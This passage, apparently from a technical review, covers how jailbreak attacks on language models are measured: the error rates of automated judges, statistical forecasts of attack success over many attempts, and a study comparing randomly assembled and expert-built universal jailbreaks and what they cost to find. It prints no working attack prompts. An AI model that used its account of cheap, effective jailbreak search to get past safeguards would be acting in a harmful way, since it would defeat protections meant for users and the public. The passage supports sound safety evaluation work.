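| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | no real successes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0%) | no real successes |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |

The judge rarely reported a false success but missed nearly a quarter of the real ones, which is what one would expect from a test with three hurdles. The misses, which are unsafe errors, were most common in biology, at 33%, and least common in cybersecurity, at 11%. False positives were most common in chemistry, at 7.6%, and below 3% everywhere else. (Biology had none, but the sample contained only 20 failed biology attempts.)

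Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The similar error rates on Grok and Gemini support this, but the judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT is unknown because the samples from those models contained no successful jailbreaks. In the first round of labelling, annotators marked five GPT-5.5 responses as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had missed. In a second round, reviewers decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. Because there were so few cases, relabelling five responses changed the judge's miss rate on GPT-5.5 from 100% to unknown.

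### False positives over many attempts

A small false-positive rate matters much more when an attacker can try again. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.023)^N

This is 2.3% for one attempt, 21% for ten and 90% for a hundred, so by this calculation a perfectly safe model would have an ASR@100 of about 90%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on some requests and make none on others, but it could still be far above zero.

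*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in real attacks. It ran five attacks on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had counted as successes. Only 1,437 (22%) were actually harmful. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before adjustment for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

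*A Coin Flip for Safety* then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these responses, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier, which had scored 88.3% in Mu's test, was right about only 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified requests. The two results are compatible because *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that had already passed one judge, which left out the failures that are easy to recognise. Its figures are too pessimistic for an ordinary mix of responses, but they are more relevant to a long campaign in which one apparent success is enough.

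Asking more judges helps less than it might seem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Another remedy is to ask the same judge several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, and proposes counting a success only if every verdict agrees. This removes random false positives, but not mistakes the judge makes every time, and it causes the judge to miss more real successes. If FAR.AI's judge had an independent 76.4% chance of recognising a real success on each call, it would do so three times in a row only 45% of the time.

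A judge's misses matter most when an attack must work repeatedly to count as a success. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. With their judge's overall error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured rate to average 75%. With the 33% miss rate for biology, even an attack that always worked would have a measured rate of only 67% on average. This may partly explain why their random search found no universal biology jailbreaks, but an expert's attacks produced ten against Grok 4.3, so the judge doesn't make them impossible to find.

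### Correcting a measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. The standard method comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by solving the equation for the expected observed rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge is better than guessing.

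Suppose FAR.AI's judge reports success on 10% of responses. Given its false-positive rate of 0.023 and miss rate of 0.236, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 10.4%. The correction is small because the false positives and misses almost cancel out. At higher success rates, misses outnumber false positives, so if the true rate were 40%, the judge would report about 32%.

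The error rates are estimates, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.1% to 4.4% for false positives and 18.7% to 29.3% for misses. Error rates within those intervals would put the corrected rate between about 7% and 13%.

If the judge reports 2%, the formula gives −0.4%. A negative success rate is impossible, so either the sample was unlucky or the judge makes fewer false positives on this model than it did in the check. Rounding the answer up to zero would not show that the model is safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that without human labels, even a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate, because the judge may be missing every case.

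The formula also requires error rates measured on a representative mix of responses. FAR.AI's check is difficult to reuse because FAR.AI deliberately balanced the accepted and rejected responses in its sample from Grok and Gemini. Of the 194 responses that the judge counted as successes, 188 were real successes, and so were 58 of the 206 that it rejected. Suppose the judge had accepted only 100 of every 1,000 responses in the runs that the sample came from. If the same proportions held, about 97 of those 100 would be real successes, along with about 253 of the 900 rejected responses. The judge would have missed 72% of the real successes, and the true rate would be 35%, compared with the 10.4% from the formula.

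That acceptance rate is hypothetical, and the proportions would differ for a model that is harder to break. But it means the 23.6% miss rate comes from a sample in which the judge had accepted about half of the Grok and Gemini responses.

These error rates are for single responses, so a tester can't use them directly to correct ASR@100. That correction requires the judge's error rates for whole requests after 100 attempts.

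### Error rates that differ between models

Suppose attacks succeed on 12% of attempts against model A and 10% against model B. On A, the judge misses 40% of the successes and counts 1% of the failures as successes. On B, it misses 20% of the successes and counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rates are then 8.1% for A and 12.5% for B, so B looks more vulnerable even though it is the safer model. A larger sample would narrow the confidence intervals around these rates without correcting the ranking.

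Correcting a judge's verdicts on two models with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026) gives an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any lead for Gemma.

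The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers but noticeably better on Qwen's. The correction divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, which is close to zero for a poor judge, so small mistakes in estimating the error rates become large ones in the result. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

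Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate in a human-labelled sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ clearly between models. For jailbreaks, this means labelling some responses from every model compared. This is hardest for the most secure models, which may produce no real successes to label.

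### Disagreements between human labellers

People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Two annotators independently labelled 20% of FAR.AI's sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Given FAR.AI's mix of labels, that means they agreed on about 90% of the responses. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

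The judge agreed with the first set of human labels on 516 of 600 responses (86%). Reviewers then relabelled the 84 disagreements without seeing the judge's verdict or the original label. They sided with the judge on 18, which raised the agreement to 89.0%. This figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because the reviewers didn't recheck the 516 agreements, where new labels could only have lowered it.

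Other datasets have similar disagreements between annotators. Three annotators of JailMeter-Eva had a kappa of 0.86 on 100 of its 330 responses. JailbreakQR's annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, of 0.82.

Annotators can also agree perfectly while following a rule that doesn't suit the tester's purpose. A half-complete answer counts as a success in Mu's version of JailbreakQR and as a failure in JailMeter-Eva. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. That rule is a reasonable test of whether the safeguards failed, but it would overestimate harm if used as a forecast.

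Experts in the relevant field could settle whether an answer was correct and useful. FAR.AI's annotators weren't specialists in weapons or biology, so they checked only whether an answer was detailed enough for an expert to assess. Outside experts had reviewed some of the harmful requests, but not the models' responses. Research cited by Timm and colleagues suggests that jailbreaks impair capable models less than weaker ones, so detailed answers may be becoming more likely to be correct. But experts can disagree too. Two experts rated each of the reviewed requests, and in chemistry and explosives they sometimes differed on whether a request was clearly harmful.

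### Re-checking claimed successes

An improvement that takes less work is to have people re-check every success the judge reports. If a model is hard to break, there won't be many. The confirmed total is a lower bound on the number of real successes, since it omits those the judge rejected.

To estimate how many successes the judge missed, people also need to label a random sample of the responses it rejected. Suppose a judge accepts 200 of 10,000 responses, and reviewers confirm 150 of them. The reviewers then read 300 of the 9,800 rejected responses and find no successes. By the 3/n rule, up to about 1% of the rejected responses, or 98, could still be successes. The true rate for the campaign is therefore between 1.5% and about 2.5%, assuming the reviewers are right.

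This method works even if the judge's error rates differ between models or attacks, so it is the safest choice for a campaign that will serve as ground truth. It requires a lot of human review when successes are rare. To show that less than 0.01% of the rejected responses were real successes, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them and find no successes.

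## Tests of small-sample forecasts against longer runs of the same attack

Even with a perfect judge, testers can rarely make as many attempts as attackers might. They can forecast the result of a long campaign from a short one, and occasionally run the long campaign to check the method. Password researchers worked out how to do this for guess numbers.

### Estimating a guess number from a sample

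Markov models and PCFGs give every possible password a probability, and an attacker who uses one tries the most probable passwords first. A password's guess number therefore depends on how many others have a higher probability. Counting them is slow. Kelley and colleagues ran a cluster of 64 machines for several days to simulate one PCFG attack.

In 2015, Dell'Amico and Filippone explained in *Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* how to estimate the count from a random sample. The model generates n passwords, each with the probability that the model gives it. The estimator ignores those that are less likely than the target password and computes

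passwords ahead of the target ≈ (1/n) × Σ 1/p

where p is the probability of each remaining password in the sample.

Suppose the model generates four passwords with probabilities 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, and the target has a probability of 0.005. The first three are more likely than the target, so the estimate is (10 + 20 + 100)/4 = 32.5. The fourth adds nothing, because the attacker would try it after the target.

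The weights make up for uneven sampling. A password with a probability of 0.01 turns up about once in 100 draws, so each appearance counts for 100. Averaged over many samples, every password ahead of the target contributes exactly 1 to the estimate. Dell'Amico and Filippone proved that the estimate is correct on average and that its typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The model generates the sample only once, and the estimator can then look up any password in a fraction of a second.

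They also checked the estimates against true ranks, which they found by full enumeration. For two Markov models, a PCFG, and a model that varies how many earlier characters it uses, they generated every password with a probability above 2^-20, or about one in a million. They then made five estimates, each from a new sample. On a graph of the whole range, the gap between the lowest and highest of the five was too small to see.

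That check covers only the easiest passwords. Since probabilities add up to 1, a model can give at most about a million passwords a probability above one in a million, yet Dell'Amico and Filippone report guess numbers as high as 2^80, or about 10^24, which is too many to enumerate. For harder passwords, the evidence that the estimates are accurate is the proof and the agreement between repeated samples. A sample of 100 to 1,000 passwords was enough to get the order of magnitude right, and with 100,000 the relative error was around 1%. The estimates were much less precise for the strongest passwords, because a sample seldom contains a password nearly as unlikely as the target, and a single one greatly changes the estimate when it appears.

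*Revisiting Monte Carlo Strength Evaluation* (Stanek, 2024) later made the estimates slightly more precise by improving the sampling, and faster by calculating more in advance.

The proof works because a guesser can calculate the probability of any password. A jailbreak tester has to infer the probability that a request will break, using attempts that mostly fail. To forecast beyond those attempts, the tester must assume something about the requests that haven't broken yet.

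### SABER's forecast from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER. It assumes that each harmful request has a fixed probability θ of breaking at each attempt, and that attempts are independent. A forecast of ASR@N then depends on how θ varies between requests. The method has three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the Beta distribution that best explains the counts. A Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and its two parameters, α and β, determine its shape.
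3. Use α to extend the success rate from n attempts to N.

The formula for the last step is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Most requests that survive N attempts have a θ of about 1/N or less. Near zero, the share of a Beta distribution below a value x is proportional to x^α. The number of surviving requests therefore follows a power law, falling by a factor of 10^α each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

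If ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.3, then 40% of requests have not succeeded within 100 attempts. Multiplying that by 10^-0.3, or about 0.5, leaves 20%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 80%. With the same ASR@100, the forecast would be 68% if α were 0.1 and 96% if α were 1.

A tester can also use the formula to find how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. To reach 95% in this example, the attacker would need 100 × (0.40/0.05)^(1/0.3), or about 102,000 attempts per request. With an α of 1, 800 would be enough. (Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

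The simple alternative is to treat each request's observed success rate as its true rate. This goes wrong for requests with no successes in the short campaign, because it predicts that no later attempt will succeed either. If a request's true rate is 1 in 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but only a 14% chance that 1,000 will.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the ground truth. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, forecast ASR@1000 from them, and repeated this five times. SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method.

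Forecasting was fairly easy for half of the combinations because their true ASR@1000 was above 97%. For the other six, which were harder, the published figures give a mean error of 2.5 percentage points for SABER and 17.3 for the simple method.

However, SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which understates the risk. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Errors measured in percentage points can also look small when the attack fails on few requests. In one combination, the attack still failed on 1.3% of requests after 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 3.6%, nearly three times as many, but the error is only 2.3 percentage points.

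The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, it tended to fail because the attack succeeded almost always or almost never on too many requests. The mean error was 2.9 points for those three and 1.2 for the rest, so a bad fit is a useful warning of larger errors. SABER still beat the simple method where the fit was bad.

A Beta distribution also implies that every request will break eventually. If some never do, the success rate will level off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for unbreakable requests, but we can't tell from a short campaign how many there are, because an unbreakable request and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking per attempt will usually both survive 100 attempts. The difference has little effect on the success rate at 1,000 attempts but a large one at a million, where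 this test has no measured rate to compare with the forecast.

Drawing the short campaign from the log of the long one keeps the model, judge and requests identical, so the comparison tests almost nothing but the extrapolation. But a developer usually wants to know about requests that aren't on the list. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER to only 40 of the requests, the mean error rose to 2.9 points. Their simulations suggest spreading attempts over more requests instead of making many at each. With 10,000 attempts in total, they estimated α most precisely from 1,000 requests with ten attempts each.

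### Forecasting the most effective prompt

ASR@N is an average over requests, but a developer may worry more about the single most effective prompt that anyone will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a much smaller set of prompts to estimate how effective that prompt will be.

A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look harmless if a tester tries it once. The forecasting method therefore needs the probability itself. Testers can sometimes calculate it from the model's outputs, and otherwise have to estimate it by sampling many responses.

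The forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each prompt with elicitation probability p, Jones and colleagues calculate a score:

−log(−log p)

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect from a larger set of prompts.

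Suppose that among 1,000 prompts the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. A line through those two points shrinks the exponent by a third whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. The most effective of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 10^-2.7, or 1 in 460, and the most effective of 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1 in 60. If the best prompt in the sample had a probability of 10^-4.5, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 340. The real fit is steadier because it uses ten prompts, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is still sensitive to which prompts are in the sample.

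For their main test, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models behind them. The log-normal method, which they used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten.

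| Measure | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value fit was better on both measures, and it made fewer than half as many unsafe errors. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its mean log error was still 1.7, which is a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the close 72% contribute at most 0.72 of the 1.7, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer relying on a single forecast could not easily tell whether it was one of the close ones.

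Most of this test measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of a jailbreak, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test that came closer to measuring jailbreaks, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The mean log error was only 0.17, although rates estimated from so few responses can't vary over as many powers of ten as the exact-sentence probabilities. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. Searching for a key term is a crude way to identify harmful responses, so this test is better evidence about extrapolation than about harm.

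The same fit can forecast the chance that at least one prompt succeeds when each gets a single response. This chance can be high even if no prompt is very effective. For example, it is 86% for 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. Forecasts of it from samples of 1,000 prompts had a mean log error of 1.3, against 2.5 for the log-normal.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose whether an automated tester should use many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts seem precise enough to detect large differences in risk but not small ones.

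### Much rarer outputs

Wu and Hilton tested a much longer extrapolation, in which the ground truth came from about 65,000 times as many runs as the estimates. They developed the methods on four types of input and used four others only after the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets, so they probably hadn't tuned the methods too closely to the first four.

The most accurate estimators used importance sampling, which relies on the same weighting as the password estimator. Suppose one in ten million of a model's inputs is of a certain kind, and half the inputs of that kind produce the unwanted output. A tester could raise that kind's share of the sampled inputs to 10%, a million times its normal share, and count each success as one millionth. Successes would occur on 5% of runs, giving the correct estimate of 5 in 100 million.

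This method requires the tester to find the dangerous inputs first. If the search misses them, the estimate is zero or far too low. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that don't need any successes. One splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 2^16 real runs give 2^32 artificial ones. It is less accurate but might still work where a search is hopeless.

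The error measure also affects what a good forecaster should report. Wu and Hilton wanted a measure that depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, because under squared error an estimate of 10^-5 for a true probability of 10^-9 would look almost perfect, despite being 10,000 times too high.

Wu and Hilton also wanted a proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for reporting what they really expect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-9. The best answer under Wu and Hilton's formula is the average, about 5 × 10^-6. Under squared log error, the best answer is 10^-7, which is 50 times lower. A developer who wants to predict the number of jailbreaks needs the average, so log error could reward forecasts that are systematically too low. In this experiment, however, squared log error gave qualitatively the same results.

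The test makes the estimators look more useful than they would be in practice. Several estimators often returned zero, for which the formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with three fitted constants. For each output they scored, they fitted the constants using the true probabilities of the other outputs. A developer with a new model wouldn't have those probabilities, and getting them would take the long run that the estimator is supposed to replace.

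### Does success follow a power law?

SABER's extrapolation depends on α staying the same as attempts increase. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that α changes. On Qwen2.5 7B, the exponent that best described the growth rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

Biroli attributes this to the success rates of different requests following a roughly log-normal distribution, not a Beta. A log-normal has fewer requests with extremely low success rates, so each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger share of the surviving requests. In the earlier example, 20% of requests survived 1,000 attempts. If the exponent α stayed at 0.3, 10% would survive 10,000, but if it rose to 0.6 for the last tenfold increase, only 5% would. A rising exponent could also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

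Biroli compared the laws by fitting them to results for up to 100 random variations of each of 400 requests and testing them on a separate run with 10,000 variations. The judges were Granite, HarmBench's classifier, and a rule requiring both to agree. The table gives the mean log error in the share of requests that survived.

| Model | Judge | Biroli's law | SABER's Beta law | Simple power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
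| Qwen2.5 3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Both | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Both | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

An error of 0.09 means the forecast number of survivors was off by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 0.29 means it was off by a factor of nearly 2. Biroli's law was the most accurate in every row. It also generally did better when Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and tested it on the other half, which is closer to what a developer needs.

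To fit the laws, Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, which is three times the 10,000 per request used in the long run. Both laws were fitted to the same data, so the comparison is fair to the Beta law, but it doesn't show that the new law would be more accurate with the 100 attempts per request that Feng and colleagues used. On the smaller model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 variations.

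A forecast that correctly predicts a judge's verdicts can also be wrong about jailbreaks if the judge counts harmless responses as successes. Biroli read a sample and found that only 14% of Granite's reported successes on the smaller model were harmful.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a more abrupt change. Without an attack, they found that the share of surviving requests falls as a power of the number of attempts, k. A strong attack on a weak model adds an exponential factor:

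share surviving ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here C, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data, and μ is zero when there is no exponential factor. The growth stayed close to a power law for a stronger model, labeled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, but not for Llama 3.2 3B.

In their account, a power law appears when some requests are almost perfectly safe, but a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of breaking. If that minimum were 0.5% per attempt and 40% of requests had survived 100 attempts, at most 0.4% could survive 1,000. The true ASR@1000 would be at least 99.6%, but a tester who had assumed an α of 0.3 would have forecast 80%.

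Biroli suggests that the exponential drop may come from the benchmark's finite size. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once that request is the only one likely to survive, the average falls exponentially because that request's chance of survival does. In Biroli's data, the drop came later when the list was longer, as expected if this explanation is right.

That is good evidence about Biroli's experiment, but it doesn't settle the question for Halder and colleagues, who used stronger attacks. Repeating their attacks with much longer lists would help identify the cause of the drop. If the drop kept moving to higher numbers of attempts as the lists grew, list length would be the likely cause. If it stayed where it was, the attack had probably removed the safest requests.

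For now, testers shouldn't assume that the same law holds at every number of attempts. Both a rising exponent and an exponential drop would make SABER's forecasts too low, while unbreakable requests would make them too high. A published forecast should therefore give the largest number of attempts at which anyone has checked it.

### Other attacks and attackers who learn

Feng and colleagues' results include an accurate forecast that would mislead a developer. For an attack called ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, SABER predicted an ASR@1000 of 74%, and the true figure was 75%. Another published attack, Jailbreak-R1, reached 99.97% on the same model with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. A developer could not have learned this from the ADV-LLM log, which only records how often ADV-LLM works.

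Even similar attacks can need separate forecasts. Biroli tested two methods of randomly altering requests to Qwen2.5 3B. The fitted parameters imply that a typical request succeeded on about 1.4% of attempts with one method, and on 0.7% or 5% with the other, depending on how strongly it altered the request. The variation in success rates between requests also differed, and this variation determines how quickly overall success grows with more attempts.

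All these forecasts assume that later attempts are drawn from the same distribution as earlier ones, which is false if the attacker learns. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each of the first 500 attempts at a request, then discovers an approach that works one time in five. A forecast based on the early attempts would put the chance of success within 1,000 attempts at 63%, but the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded by attempt 600. Sampling more attempts of the first kind would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

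KoreLogic's campaign against the LongComplex passwords was similar, with nearly all its successes coming after its analyst rewrote the rules. Extending the early part of that curve would have badly underestimated how many passwords the campaign eventually cracked, even if the forecasting method had worked well on an attack with fixed rules.

Jones and colleagues say they studied only attackers who don't adapt, and that their test and deployment prompts came from the same source. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. These are reasonable limits for a test of extrapolation.

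A developer could depend less on one attack by forecasting several and using the highest forecast at each number of attempts, since the ranking of attacks can change as attempts increase. Min_auto does much the same for password crackers. The highest forecast would still cover only attacks that the developer had thought to run.

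## Tests of automated attacks against human experts

Even a perfect forecast of an automated attack doesn't show how much better a skilled person would do. In earlier studies, people often broke models that had done well in automated tests. The closest counterpart to the KoreLogic experiment is the test behind FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard. Timm and colleagues attacked the same models with randomly chosen jailbreaks and with jailbreaks that an expert had put together.

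### Random search and an expert's choices

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them into what they call variants. More than 10^8 variants are valid, far too many to run, so they tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that one experienced tester had specified by hand. The tester worked at FAR.AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, whereas KoreLogic was an outside firm.

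Both samples covered the same 23 basic strategies about equally. Within each strategy, the expert favoured building blocks with a good record and left out those that seemed likely to fail.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. To save money, Timm and colleagues ran it in three stages, treating each domain separately:

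1. Every variant faced eight requests and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 75% (54 requests) counted as universal jailbreaks.

In this table, a variant counts once even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
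|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say the expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. But the expert had only half as many variants, so comparing percentages is fairer. By percentage, the expert did 12 times better on Grok and 26 times better on Gemini.

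The 75% threshold exaggerates the difference in skill. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak only if it succeeds on at least 54 requests, so a moderate rise in the average success rate can produce a very large rise in the number of universal jailbreaks.

Much of the expert's advantage probably came from avoiding building blocks that didn't help. The five that the expert used much more often than random search all raised the success rate, while five that only random search used had almost no effect or lowered it. Software could also identify the useful ones by running a few hundred random variants, measuring how much each building block helps, and choosing the next batch accordingly. Timm and colleagues didn't try this, so it is unclear how much of the gap a second automated round would close.

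The zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out universal jailbreaks. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 1,000 random variants means that up to 0.3% of all variants could still be universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 in a set of 10^8. The rule doesn't apply to the expert's 500 failures, because the expert didn't choose those variants at random.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

Timm and colleagues also expressed their results in dollars. Their simplest measure divides what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively. For Grok in cybersecurity alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at $24.

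Real attackers may need only one jailbreak and can stop once they have it. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who takes variants in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried per success × duplicate factor

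Suppose an attempt costs one cent and 10% of variants pass the quick check. The attacker makes an average of 8 + (0.10 × 95) = 17.5 attempts per variant, costing 17.5 cents. If one variant in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is $8.75 before applying the duplicate factor.

Leaving out biology, where random search found nothing on either model, this method gives a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Without the quick check, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

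Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the order of the models seems reliable. The order of the domains is less reliable because it depends on how cost is calculated. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but by the modelled cost it was the most expensive of the four that random search broke, at $206. A developer deciding which domain to fix first could reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

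**Near-duplicates.** Ten working variants may all exploit the same weakness. To allow for this, Timm and colleagues measured how many building blocks each pair of variants shares, as a fraction of all the blocks in either one. They then calculated an effective number of distinct successes:

effective number = (Σw)² / ΣΣ(w_u × w_v × overlap between u and v)

Here w is the chance that a variant passes both of the attacker's checks, and the double sum covers every pair of variants u and v, including each variant paired with itself. If ten variants are equally good and every two different variants have an overlap of 0.5, the effective number is 100/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8. The duplicate factor is then 10/1.8, so the estimated cost is about 5.5 times what it would be for ten completely different variants.

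The duplicate factor doesn't fit the assumed attacker. If ten of 1,000 variants work, someone testing them in random order will need 91 tries on average to find the first, whether or not the ten are near-copies. The factor therefore makes a model look harder to break than it is, which is an unsafe error. It would make more sense as a measure of how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix.

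When no variant works, the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues replace the zero with three successes, following the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, and get a lower bound of about $14,200. They say with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists.

The figure is a bound on only the average cost. If one variant in 333 worked, an attacker who spent a tenth of the average would still have nearly a 10% chance of finding one that worked. The figure also looks rough, because it is the same for every unbroken model and domain, whether or not the attacker uses the quick check. By the published formula, skipping the check could raise the cost by a factor of up to 13.

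All these costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI recommends using them to compare models and not as market prices.

### How much the 0.93 correlation shows

The average success rates of the random and expert variants had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 across the five domains on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the same weak points and did not find new ones. If that holds generally, a developer could use a low-effort random search to learn which domains are most vulnerable to an expert, even though the search badly underestimates the expert's success rate.

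The developer could correct the underestimate much more accurately by multiplying the odds by a constant than by multiplying the rate. The expert's rate on Grok was 12 times the random rate, but the same multiplier would predict 22% for Gemini, where the true rate was 46%. The expert raised the odds of a variant being universal by a factor of 50 on Grok and 47 on Gemini. This similarity may be a coincidence, since there are only two models and random search found just 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the Gemini factor could be anywhere from about 30 to 75.

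The same calculation shows that the random search revealed little about the two stronger models. The search put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of universal jailbreaks. Multiplying those odds by 50 gives a rate of 13%, or about 65 universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 variants. The expert found none, but the developer could not have known this from random search alone.

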